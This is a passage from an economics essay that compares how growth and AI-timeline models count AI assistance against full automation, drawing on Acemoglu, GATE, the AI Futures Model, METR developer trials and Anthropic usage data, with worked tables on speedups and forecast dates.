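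That effect is about 16 times as large as Acemoglu's. If labor earns 60% of national income, 1.8 points a year of labor productivity growth correspond to about 1.1 points a year of growth in the broader productivity measure he uses, or roughly 11% over a decade. The saving per task is three times as large in Anthropic's data, and much of the remaining difference must come from applying the savings to more of the economy's work.

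The 80% saving is probably too high, because transcripts leave out the time users spend checking or repairing the answer after the conversation ends. If that took another 18 minutes on the average task, the saving would fall from 80% to 60%, and the speedup from 5 to 2.5. People also bring Claude the tasks they expect it to handle well.

In January 2026, Anthropic added success rates to its data and found that Claude fails more often on tasks that would take a person longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that adjusting for success lowered the estimated productivity gain from 1.8 percentage points a year to between 1.0 and 1.2. Allowing for essential tasks that AI cannot speed up lowers the estimate further.

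Discounting for failure is an improvement, but a discount that only multiplies each saving by a success rate still overstates the time saved, because it leaves out the time spent checking failed attempts. In the earlier example of a 60-minute task with a 15-minute check, a success saves 45 minutes. At a 70% success rate, the discounted saving would be 31.5 minutes, but the person actually saves 27. At 25%, the discounted saving would be about 11 minutes, but she actually saves nothing.

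Success rates also depend on the person working with the AI. When other software sends Claude a task directly, the success rate falls to 50% for tasks of about 3.5 hours. In conversations on Claude.ai, where the user can correct Claude and try again, Anthropic estimates that the rate would fall to 50% only for tasks of about 19 hours. Some of this difference may come from which tasks people choose to bring. But if even half of it comes from the user's guidance, then AI's record on its own, which is all the threshold rule uses, is a poor guide to what AI adds when a person is involved.

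Users also seem to get better at working with AI. In Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026), people who had used Claude for at least six months had a 10% higher success rate, and neither their choice of tasks nor their country explained the difference. They may have learned from experience, or people who were already good with AI may have adopted it early and kept using it. If they learned, the productivity gain from assistance can grow even when the AI doesn't change. A model that assumes a fixed cost saving can't represent that growth.

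Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) matched conversations to occupations and compared the best-paid third with the worst-paid third. In the best-paid third, Claude produced 1.34 times as much per turn, and users took 1.53 times as many turns. If the additional AI work had replaced human effort, users should have taken fewer turns. The pattern looks more like assistance than replacement, at least in chat and in Cowork, Anthropic's tool for office work.

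### AI that can advise and AI that can work alone

A cost saving measures how much AI helps, but not what limits that help. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) addresses this limit by modeling how people with different amounts of knowledge organize their work. Golub recommended this research in his review of GATE for Epoch AI.

Everyone in the model has one unit of time and a level of knowledge *z* between 0 and 1. Each piece of work comes with a problem of unknown difficulty, also between 0 and 1. If a person's knowledge exceeds the difficulty, she solves the problem and produces one unit of output. Otherwise she produces nothing. A person working alone therefore produces *z* on average.

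She can also ask someone more knowledgeable. Answering takes the expert a fixed amount of time *h*, whether or not the expert knows the solution. People therefore sort themselves into "workers", who take on the routine cases, and "solvers", who handle only the ones the workers can't. Since a worker with knowledge *z* needs help with a share 1 − z of her cases, one solver can support

n = 1 / (h · (1 − z))

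workers. If h is 0.5 and the workers' knowledge is 0.6, a solver can support five of them. With a solver whose knowledge is 0.9, the five workers produce 4.5 units, whereas the six people would produce 3.9 working separately.

Ide and Talamàs then add AI agents that all have the same knowledge and run on a fixed supply of computing power. An autonomous agent can do anything a person with that knowledge could, as a worker or a solver, while a non-autonomous agent can only give advice. They assume computing power is abundant, meaning it can run more agents than people have time to work with.

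Suppose AI's knowledge is 0.85 and h is 0.5. An expert who can solve every problem can then support about 13.3 autonomous AI workers. Together they produce 13.3 units, the computing costs 11.3, and she keeps 2, twice what she would produce alone. Agents that no person has time to help can still work by themselves, producing 0.85 units each. If AI can only advise, nobody can use those extra agents, so some computing goes unused and the price of computing falls to zero.

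This makes the difference between assistance and automation precise. Once people have all the advice they can use, another unit of computing adds 0.85 units of output if AI is autonomous and nothing if it is not. The number of people therefore limits the output of assisted workers. Acemoglu's savings have the same limit because they come from a given amount of human work, but GATE's digital workers do not have this limit. Ide and Talamàs prove that total output is always higher with autonomous AI.

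Who gains also depends on whether AI can work alone. Someone who can solve no problems alone earns 0.85 in this example when AI can only advise, because the advice is free and the AI can't act on it itself. With autonomous AI she earns 0.425, because the computing power that advises her could produce output elsewhere, so she has to pay for it. Experts do better with autonomous AI, which takes over routine work and leaves them the hard cases. Ide and Talamàs use this difference to reconcile two sets of studies. Trials of AI assistants, such as the one in customer support, often find the largest gains among the least skilled workers, while other research finds that AI helps skilled workers and substitutes for the less skilled.

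In their model, autonomous AI with a worker's knowledge also pushes people out of routine work and into solving problems, while AI with a solver's knowledge pushes them back into routine work. A constant ρ can't capture this change. But AI's knowledge is fixed in each version of the model, so the model compares two economies without describing the path between them. It also doesn't explain where the computing power comes from.

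The figure of 13.3 AI workers also depends on a less obvious assumption, that whoever fails to solve a problem knows it and asks for help. The translator's machine draft doesn't show where it is wrong. If the expert had to look at every case, and still spent half a unit of time on each one the AI got wrong, she would gain from using AI only if each look took less than 7.5% of the time a worker spends on a case. So an AI that knows enough to be a valuable worker can still be useless to her if it can't tell when it is wrong.

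Ide and Talamàs study only the two extremes, and they acknowledge that most uses of AI fall in between. The June 2026 data suggest that autonomy also depends on more than the AI itself. Anthropic rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much Claude decided for itself. The rating was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, than in chat and Cowork, and still 0.26 points higher when both used the same class of model, Sonnet. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork, but one human prompt in Claude Code.

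### Paying for accuracy

How far to automate can also be a business decision. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, firms choose how accurate to make an AI system and leave the work it can't do to people. The model's central claim is that each improvement in accuracy costs more than the last. Performance improves predictably with more data, larger models and longer training, but each improvement requires a larger increase in all three.

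In a made-up example, a firm spends $1 million a year on a task, and the AI becomes four times as expensive each time the share of the task left to people halves.

| Share of work left to people | Cost of AI | Cost of remaining labor | Total | Total per firm if ten firms share the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $4,000 | $500,000 | $504,000 | $500,400 |
| 25% | $16,000 | $250,000 | $266,000 | $251,600 |
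| 12.5% | $64,000 | $125,000 | $189,000 | $131,400 |
| 5% | $400,000 | $50,000 | $450,000 | $90,000 |
| 1% | $10 million | $10,000 | $10.01 million | $1.01 million |

A firm on its own would stop at about 12.5%, because going further would cost more than the labor it saved, though it is technically possible. Ten firms sharing the system would continue to about 6%. So a task can stay partly human because automating the rest isn't worth the cost. This can't happen in GATE, where the only obstacle to automation is a lack of effective compute.

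The MIT model uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty, to convert accuracy into hours saved. Choosing among eight equally likely categories involves three bits of entropy. An AI that narrows the choice to two leaves one bit, and the time a person needs to decide falls roughly in proportion. This method suits vision tasks, such as sorting images into types of defect. It fits less well when a person has to read everything to find a mistake, as the translator does with a machine draft.

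The researchers applied the model to 420 visual tasks in 263 occupations. They surveyed 3,778 workers and other experts on how accurate the work has to be, and used the language model GPT-4o to break each task into visual decisions. At the scale of single firms, automation made economic sense for about 11% of the pay for these tasks, and most of the labor saved came from partial automation. Krass reports that this kind of automation is attractive for less than 4% of all US labor pay. The share rises sharply if one provider can serve the whole economy, and firms that adopt such a system typically leave people only a small part of the task.

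If Acemoglu used 11% instead of 23%, his estimated productivity gain would fall from 0.66% to about 0.3%. But the 11% figure is for vision systems that firms develop for themselves, while language models are already sold to everyone by a few companies. The MIT model implies that the share should be much higher when systems are sold this way.

The MIT paper calls partial automation "often the long-run cost-minimizing outcome, not merely a transitional phase", which seems too strong. In the example, each tenfold fall in the cost of accuracy cuts the human share by a little more than half. After a thousandfold fall, people would do only about 1.3% of the work, though automating that last bit would still cost more than it saved. If customers would accept that error rate, the firm could stop using people entirely. How long partial automation lasts depends on how fast the whole cost curve falls,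 and the model takes that curve as given.

### Assistance and automation in one model

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026) counts both automated and assisted work. It divides tasks into "instances", such as one review of one contract, so AI can take part in some reviews and not others. A scenario specifies the share of tasks AI affects (*m*), the share of their instances that involve AI (*d*), and how far AI lowers the cost of each instance (*a*, in logarithms). It also specifies an automation share (*ψ*), the fraction of these instances that AI performs outright. In the rest, AI makes a worker more productive.

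The productivity gain again follows from Hulten's theorem. With labor earning 60% of income, it is approximately

0.6 · m · d · a

In the middle scenario for 2030, AI affects 30% of tasks and is used in 40% of the instances of those tasks, or 12% of all instances. The log cost of each of these instances falls by 0.45, a cost reduction of about 36%. The resulting gain is about 3%. The formula does not include the automation share, because a cost saving has the same effect whether a person or AI does the work.

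Output does depend on it. The table shows solutions to the model's equations for the middle scenario with three different automation shares. For simplicity, the solutions assume that AI creates no new tasks for people, that everyone has a job and that research is unaffected. All changes are relative to an economy without AI.

| AI-involved instances that AI performs outright | GDP | Capital stock | Wages | Labor's share of income |
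|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +4.6% | +4% | +4.1% | 59.7% |
| Half | +8.7% | +14% | +1.8% | 56.2% |
| All | +13.1% | +25% | −1.0% | 52.5% |

Automation adds more to GDP than assistance with the same cost saving because it moves work from labor, which is in fixed supply, to capital, which the economy can build more of. Assistance is better for wages, and it also adds a significant amount to GDP. A modeler who applied the threshold rule to the middle row would count only the automated half of the instances and get a GDP gain of 6.2% instead of 8.7%, missing nearly 30% of the total.

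Assistance frees less labor for other work than the time it saves. When contract reviews become cheaper, customers want more of them. With the model's elasticity of 0.5, about half of the saved time goes into more of the same work, and the other half becomes available for other work. Of the translator's four saved hours, about two would go to additional translation and two to something else.

The published scenarios for 2030 have GDP gains of 1.6%, 8.3% and 32%. The lowest is slightly above Acemoglu's estimate. In the highest, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work and GDP grows by 15% a year. The researchers did not assign probabilities to the scenarios. They also surveyed 10,980 US adults, whose median answers were close to the middle scenario. Users can enter their own expectations in Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, a public version of the model.

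This is the most direct treatment of the two together, but it leaves out the part of GATE and Davidson's model that makes growth accelerate. The scenario fixes the path of AI in advance, so neither investment nor faster research can change it. It does not separate computing from other capital, and the capital stock rises by only 3% for each 1% increase in what capital earns. The automation share also stays constant. Better AI makes assisted work more productive and spreads to more tasks, but the mix never shifts from helping with contract reviews to doing them alone, which is the change threshold models are designed to forecast.

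### When people run out of time to check

The cost savings in these models are already net of any time people spent checking the AI's work in the trials. This is reasonable while people use only a little AI, but less so when AI produces much more than anyone can read, because checking itself then limits output.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that has reached this point. By August 2026, AI agents directed by employees worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Output per person rose in programming, sales and contract processing, and the same employees produced more after they adopted new AI tools. But human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents produced. Anthropic sells these agents and uses them more heavily than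 almost any other company, so the figures are an early indication at best.

If reading AI's output takes half of a person's week, twice as much output would take the whole week. A model can represent this by limiting the AI work people can use to the smaller of what AI produces and what people have time to check. In the earlier example from GATE, an economy has 100 human translators and enough computing for 900 digital ones. Suppose AI's drafts are good but a person has to check each one, which takes a quarter as long as translating the text.

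| | 900 digital translators | 9,000 digital translators |
|---|---|---|
| GATE, before the threshold | 100 | 100 |
| GATE, after the threshold | 1,000 | 9,100 |
| A person checks every draft | 400 | 400 |

While people check everything, GATE at first counts too little work. If its threshold comes before checking stops, it then counts far too much. A cost-saving model calibrated on these translators would correctly give 400, but it would not predict the jump to 1,000 or 9,100 when the checks end. Demirer and colleagues' formula for the whole economy, which includes checking labor, partly combines the two approaches.

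Employees at Anthropic have responded with what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", building tools that make the agents' work easier to see and monitoring whole pipelines of agents instead of reading each result. In the table's terms, this reduces the time per check or the share of work checked. If a tool halved the time per check, the 100 translators could handle 800 translators' worth of drafts instead of 400. Such tools would raise output even if the AI that writes the drafts did not improve, but they would not move GATE's threshold, which depends only on effective compute.

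## How models of AI research treat researchers who use AI

When AI helps someone improve AI, every later automation threshold arrives sooner, whereas helping a translator gives the economy more translations. The thresholds in Davidson's model and GATE are levels of effective compute, which rises with better algorithms as well as with more chips. An assistant that sped up algorithm research would therefore bring forward the automation of translation, programming and plumbing, even if it could not do any research task alone. Davidson's model includes this feedback only for research tasks that AI has automated, and GATE's research equations omit it.

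How long the benefit lasts depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. Many models of software progress use the equation

growth rate of S = R / S^β

where S is the efficiency of AI software, R is yearly research output, and β measures how much harder each improvement is than the last. If AI assistance permanently doubles R, software at first improves twice as fast. Growth then slows to its old rate, by which time S is 2^(1/β) times as high as it would have been. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, puts β between 0.3 and 1 in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). A permanent doubling of research output would then make software two to ten times as efficient in the end, a gain of 0.3 to 1 orders of magnitude. Lasting acceleration requires help that keeps growing, which is difficult while people check everything,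 because checking puts a ceiling on the speedup.

### The AI Futures Model

The *AI Futures Model* forecasts how AI will speed up, and eventually take over, software research at a leading AI company. The AI Futures Project, known for its scenario *AI 2027*, released the model in December 2025. The first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace the company's entire coding staff. To qualify, it would have to be as productive on its own as the company's present coders would be without AI. The next milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, also requires AI to match the best human researcher's "research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them.

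The developers place the first milestone by extending a trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, then converting the required length into effective compute. An S-shaped automation function gives the share of coding tasks AI can do at each level of effective compute, reaching 100% at the Automated Coder. Each task follows the threshold rule. Once AI passes a task's threshold, it works somewhat faster than a human coder on that task and keeps getting faster. The model combines the tasks through a CES formula with ρ = −2, which makes the bottleneck tighter than in Davidson's model or GATE.

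The model accounts for assistance through its calibration. The developers' median estimate, around the start of 2026, was that AI was as useful to leading companies as having 1.6 times as many software engineers. They fit the automation function to this figure. But the model can produce extra coding labor only by automating tasks, so it treats the whole speedup as automation. At ρ = −2, matching the figure requires automating 27% of coding tasks if AI labor on them is unlimited, or 38% if AI only just keeps up with people. These percentages are equivalent automated shares, meaning the share of tasks AI would have to automate fully to raise output as much as the assistance does.

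The conversion matches the current speedup but may mispredict how it changes as AI improves. Suppose two companies both measure a speedup of 1.6. At the first, AI does 38% of the coding tasks alone. At the second, AI drafts all the code and people check every line. The first company's speedup can keep rising as AI automates more tasks. The second company's speedup is limited by the time spent checking until people let some code through unread. The developers have acknowledged that a model of how people delegate and review AI-written code would be more accurate, but they did not have one ready in time.

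METR's simpler model, which has 8 parameters instead of 33, makes the same conversion explicitly. Kwa sets the automated share of AI research in January 2026 at 25% to 50%, which corresponds to a speedup of 1.33 to 2. He suggests refining the estimate by running trials of people who use AI, or by asking employees how much it speeds them up. The model's median date for 99% automation of AI research is 2032. Effective compute in the model initially grows 13-fold a year, and at that rate the automated share takes 0.6 to 1.8 years to rise from 25% to 50%. Treating assistance as automation could put the model's automation curve ahead by a similar amount of time.

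The AI Futures Model is stricter about research taste. In the model, AI replaces each researcher whose taste is worse than its own and doesn't improve the others' judgment. The model therefore counts no benefit from a second opinion by an AI with slightly worse taste than a good researcher, even if that opinion stops the researcher from running a pointless experiment.

The median date for the Automated Coder is late 2030 with the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the developers. Lifland's own forecast is mid-2032, which allows for mistakes in the model and possible data shortages, with a 10% chance of a date after 2085. With his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo's settings, the date is about 2029, or 2034 if task lengths grow at a steady exponential rate. According to METR, changing only the parameter that controls whether this growth speeds up could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

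How a model counts AI's help before full automation also has a large effect on its forecast. The group's earlier model put a more demanding milestone, the "superhuman coder", in January 2027, while the new model puts it in December 2031. About two of those five years come from giving AI a smaller effect on research before the milestone. The old model left out the growing difficulty of finding improvements. It also assumed that AI halfway to the milestone, in orders of magnitude of effective compute, would provide the square root of the eventual speedup. If the eventual speedup were 25, research would already run five times as fast at that point. Automating half the tasks would instead give a speedup between 2 and 2.8 if ρ were −2.

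### Models that start from full automation

Davidson's work since 2025, at the research organization Forethought, is mostly about what happens once AI can do all the research needed to improve AI software. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider a feedback loop in which AI systems that do research make software more efficient, so the same chips can run more of these systems. If progress keeps accelerating without more chips, the result is a software intelligence explosion.

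Whether a software intelligence explosion happens depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If *r* is above 1, doubling research effort more than doubles the AI workforce, so the next doubling of software comes sooner. Each doubling takes longer than the last if *r* is below 1, unless the company adds chips. Eth and Davidson conclude that the feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) adds three inputs: the initial speedup from full automation, the distance to the limits of software efficiency, and the diminishing returns to more researchers working in parallel.

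In such models, AI assistance mainly changes the starting point. Suppose full automation makes software progress eight times as fast as it would be without AI. If assisted researchers already work at twice the old pace, full automation speeds progress up fourfold rather than eightfold, and the researchers will already have made some of the easier improvements. Assistance may also make full automation arrive sooner, but these models take its date as given.

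The AI Futures Model covers the periods before and after full automation. In 38% of its simulations, improvements in AI's research taste would be enough to make each doubling of the research speedup come faster than the one before, without more coding labor or computing power.

### From faster coding to faster progress

A reported speedup may refer to coding, to all of a researcher's work or to AI progress itself. For the same AI, the speedup is largest for coding and smallest for AI progress. Research speeds up less than coding because researchers also plan, read and interpret results, and they need computing power to test their ideas. AI progress speeds up even less because part of it comes from larger training runs, which faster research does not enlarge.

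Two published rules of thumb make it possible to follow a coding speedup through these steps. Kwa (2026) assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and in his basic version combines coding with other work at ρ = 0. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that algorithmic progress is proportional to

(research labor)^0.55 · (computing power for experiments)^0.45

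He attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to larger training runs. Suppose AI lets researchers write code eight times as fast but helps with nothing else, and computing power stays the same.

| Speed compared with no AI | Coding and other work combine at ρ = 0 | Researchers need them in fixed proportions |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| All research labor | 2.83 | 1.78 |
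| Algorithmic progress | 1.77 | 1.37 |
| AI progress | 1.51 | 1.25 |

With fixed proportions, researchers spend almost 90% of their time on work other than coding. The exponent on labor is also uncertain. Greenblatt considers values of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would change the 1.51 to 1.24 and 1.71 respectively.

The table assumes that the same people do everything faster, which Greenblatt calls serial acceleration. Adding people helps less, because much research can't proceed in parallel. In the AI Futures Model, coding speed rises with the square root of the number of coders, so 1.6 times as many engineers make coding only about 1.26 times as fast.

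These distinctions affect how to interpret a survey Anthropic ran in March 2026, in which the median employee reported a fourfold increase in output from AI. Greenblatt calculates that if this meant fourfold serial acceleration, AI progress would be about 1.75 times as fast, but he guessed that the serial speedup was actually 1.55. He wrote that a true fourfold speedup would cut his median time until an Automated Coder from four years to about 1.3. Almost all of that change would come from learning that AI was further along than he had thought, rather than from the faster progress itself.

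### Trials with software developers

Kokotajlo would rather extrapolate coding speedups than task lengths, if researchers had measured the speedups well every six months. METR's trials show why such a series of measurements is hard to produce.

The first trial ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, a speedup factor of 0.84, though the developers believed AI made them about 20% faster. The result applies to AI tools from early 2025, and by early 2026 METR thought developers were probably benefiting more from newer ones.

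In August 2025, METR began a larger trial with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, a speedup of 1.22, and the new ones took 4% less, a speedup of 1.04. Neither result rules out zero effect. METR considers the data very weak evidence because the people and tasks likely to benefit most from AI were often missing. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

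METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Timekeeping became less reliable too, since developers often worked on something else while an AI agent was running. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), found speedups of 5% to 25% depending on the developers and tasks, and about 20% overall under assumptions chosen to favor AI.

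These trials provide the data needed to model assisted labor, because the time they record for work with AI includes checking and repairing AI output. They do not show which tasks AI could have done alone, so a modeler cannot use them to place a threshold.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the selection problem by giving everyone AI and the same task. Participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a script that fine-tunes an AI model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the others reached in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot with only one task. Because nobody worked without AI, the 1.8 measures only the gain from using Fable 5 instead of Opus 4.6. A modeler would also have to account for the gain Opus 4.6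 already provided. Repeating the comparison with each new model would show how quickly assistance improves, which matters for lasting acceleration.

### Self-reports and lines of code

AI companies have a lot of data on how much faster employees feel AI makes them and how much code AI writes. Critics object that both measures overstate progress. When AI makes some work faster, people do more of it, including work that was not worth doing before. A researcher might use AI to spend ten minutes building an interactive dashboard that would have taken a week by hand. The dashboard would count as a week's work, although she would never have spent a week on it.

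A METR (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, conducted from February to April 2026, supports the objection. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported gain in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Even these figures may be too high. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value in two or more answers. METR could examine public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

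Code is easier to count but harder to interpret. Kwa starts with a figure from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He argues that this figure narrows down the gain in research labor, because researchers choose how much time to spend on code. The table gives three cases that would each produce eight times the code.

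| ρ between coding and other work | Coding speedup per hour | Time spent coding | Speedup of research labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 0 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 0.5 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

If extra code is of little use without other work, researchers spend less time coding, and only an enormous hourly speedup could explain the eightfold increase. If extra code can replace other work, they spend most of their time coding, and a modest hourly speedup could explain it. The gain in research labor is nearly the same in all three cases.

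AI may also write more lines of code to do the same job. In METR's first trial, developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code when they could use AI. Dividing by Kwa's central figure of 1.83 would reduce the eightfold increase to a factor of 4.4. If AI also speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the gain in research labor falls to a factor of between 1.84 and 2.08.

Kwa replies that wordiness can't explain most of the recent growth. Anthropic's code per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and then 8 times. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, and newer models do not seem much wordier. His central estimate is that coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

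The objection is right about the raw figures, since eight times the code is worth less than three times the research labor even before these corrections, but there is still a gain. Kwa's reply is weakest in assuming that researchers divide their time sensibly. Many may write extra code because AI has made it fun. Counting code also doesn't measure how independently AI worked, since a merged line counts the same whether a researcher studied it or never saw it.

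### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Another approach is to measure AI progress directly and work backward to the researchers. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports the results of eleven weeks that METR staff spent at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the argument.

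Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

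Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. The argument relies on Anthropic's incentives. If AI makes researchers faster, the company has a strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments, which also speeds up progress. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Computing power for experiments is a separate input, however. AI could still be an indirect cause under Tadepalli's argument if Anthropic bought more computing power because AI had made its researchers faster.

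Greenblatt's formula, run in reverse, shows how much faster research labor would have to be in each case.

| Speed of AI progress | Part of the acceleration due to faster labor | Required speedup of research labor |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 100% | 5.3 |
| 2.0 | 80% | 4.2 |
| 2.0 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 1.4 | 80% | 2.0 |

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) gives a higher estimate. She thinks doubling AI progress requires speeding up labor by a factor of roughly 4 to 9 at first, rising to perhaps 10 after several months because researchers use up the easier improvements sooner. Anthropic employees informally reported a speedup of about 12, but this is weak support for her estimate because such reports have been unreliable.

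How AI-assisted work is counted also matters when companies judge their own progress. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it. The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 report said that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

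METR measured the resulting models, so its figure includes both assisted and autonomous work and can't be split between them. Attributing the whole gain to automation implies an implausibly large amount of it. If AI progress is twice as fast and AI caused 80% of the acceleration, algorithmic progress is about 2.2 times as fast. In METR's simpler model, where the exponent on labor is at most 0.35, AI would have to have automated about 90% of research tasks to produce that speedup. Yet Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention was still the bottleneck at Anthropic in August. Either extra labor is worth more than the simpler model allows, or much of the gain comes from people working faster with AI on tasks it cannot yet do alone.

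## How far the choice moves the forecast dates

No published run of GATE or Davidson's model appears to change how assistance counts. None of GATE's three optional add-ons concerns assistance. Davidson varied his parameters one at a time and listed the seven that most affect the length of takeoff. These include the training requirement, the FLOP gap, the penalty for adding researchers in parallel and the returns to software research, but none concerns help with tasks AI cannot yet do alone. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* models partial automation, but it takes the cost of accuracy as given and so produces no dates.

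The estimates below are therefore calculated from the models' published equations, not by running the models. They suggest that once automation is under way, leaving out assistance makes output forecasts between a month and two years too late. Counting assisted tasks as automated can make forecasts too early by much more than that.

### Turning assistance into an automated share

Suppose AI makes people s times as fast on a share a of tasks and does not help with the rest. The only change to GATE's labor formula is that the amount of work done on the assisted tasks becomes s · Lᵢ instead of Lᵢ.

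Workers who can move freely will spread out until an extra hour adds the same amount to total output on every task. An extra hour adds an amount proportional to Lᵢ^(ρ−1) on an unassisted task and to s^ρ · Lᵢ^(ρ−1) on an assisted one. These are equal when each assisted task has s^(ρ/(1−ρ)) times as many workers as each unassisted task. Putting those numbers of workers back into the CES formula gives the total quantity of labor:

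X = L · (1 − a + a · s^(ρ/(1−ρ)))^((1−ρ)/ρ)

If AI instead automates a share x of tasks, and digital workers are plentiful, the total is

X = L · (1 − x)^((1−ρ)/ρ)

The two totals match when

x = a · (1 − s^(ρ/(1−ρ)))

This x is the equivalent automated share.

For example, suppose AI doubles people's speed on half of all tasks, with ρ at GATE's default of −0.65. Then 14% of the workers on the assisted tasks move to the other half, and output rises by 73% on the assisted tasks and by 14% on the rest. The total quantity of labor rises by 38%, as much as if AI had automated 12% of tasks.

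On the rising part of GATE's default curve, each tenfold increase in compute automates about 15% of all tasks, so an equivalent share can be converted into an amount of compute. The last column of the table shows this conversion, starting with 10% of tasks automated, as GATE does, and holding the capital stock fixed.

| Speedup on half of all tasks | Equivalent automated share | Orders of magnitude of compute | Rise in output |
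|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7% | 0.5 | 15% |
| 2 | 12% | 0.8 | 26% |
| 4 | 21% | 1.4 | 55% |
| 10 | 30% | 2.0 | 94% |
| No limit | 50% | 3.3 | 281% |

Doubling people's speed on half of their work raises output only as much as automating 12% of tasks, because fully automating a task with plentiful AI frees everyone who did it, and the task never limits output again. If AI labor on the automated tasks only matched what people produce per task, AI would have to automate 28% of tasks to raise output as much. GATE's digital workers are expensive when AI first becomes able to do a task, so the right figure may lie between 12% and 28% for a while.

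The result also depends on how tight the bottlenecks are. GATE lets users set ρ from −5 to −0.2, and the same assistance is equivalent to automating 22% of tasks at ρ = −5 but only 5% at ρ = −0.2. Tighter bottlenecks make assistance more valuable relative to automation because more AI labor on a few automated tasks then adds little to output. If workers cannot change tasks, the exponent ρ/(1−ρ) becomes ρ, and the equivalent share rises from 12% to 18%.

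### From compute to years

The faster effective compute grows, the less time it takes to grow by an order of magnitude. Davidson estimates that human investment alone would increase the largest training run by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year after wake-up, slowing to about 0.4 once companies could no longer devote a rising share of the world's chips to that run. Growth is faster in Kwa's model of AI research, at 13-fold a year, or about 1.1 orders of magnitude.

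| Speedup on half of all tasks | Lead at 0.4 a year | Lead at 0.7 a year | Lead at 1.1 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.2 years | 0.7 years | 0.4 years |
| 2 | 2.0 years | 1.1 years | 0.7 years |
| 4 | 3.5 years | 2.0 years | 1.2 years |
| 10 | 4.9 years | 2.8 years | 1.8 years |

These figures show how many years earlier output would reach a given level with assistance than under the threshold rule. Counting assistance does not bring forward the date when AI can do 20% or 100% of tasks alone.

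The assumption that AI helps with half of all work in the economy is generous. In Anthropic's middle scenario for 2030, AI takes part in 12% of task instances and lowers their cost by about 36%. If AI only assisted in all of those instances, the equivalent automated share would be about 2%, which would shift the forecast dates by two to four months at the two slower rates. Acemoglu's estimates, a 27% saving in labor costs on 4.6% of work, give a share of about 0.5% and a shift of roughly a month at most.

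The conversion to years works only where the curve is rising. GATE's automated share stays at 10% until effective compute reaches about 10^30.6, and the best AI at the beginning of 2025 was at about 10^28.2, even with extra runtime compute. At 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, the model therefore has more than three years in which AI takes on no new kinds of work. Any assistance during those years, however small, comes before any new automation in the model. A more useful measure for that period is how much output the model leaves out, which is a little under 4% for the assistance in Anthropic's middle scenario.

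### A higher level, but not lasting growth

Suppose AI doubles people's speed on half of whatever tasks it has not yet automated. This raises the quantity of labor by 38%, whether AI has automated 10% of tasks or 90%. Once the assistance is in place, the economy is larger than it would have been without it, but grows at the same rate.

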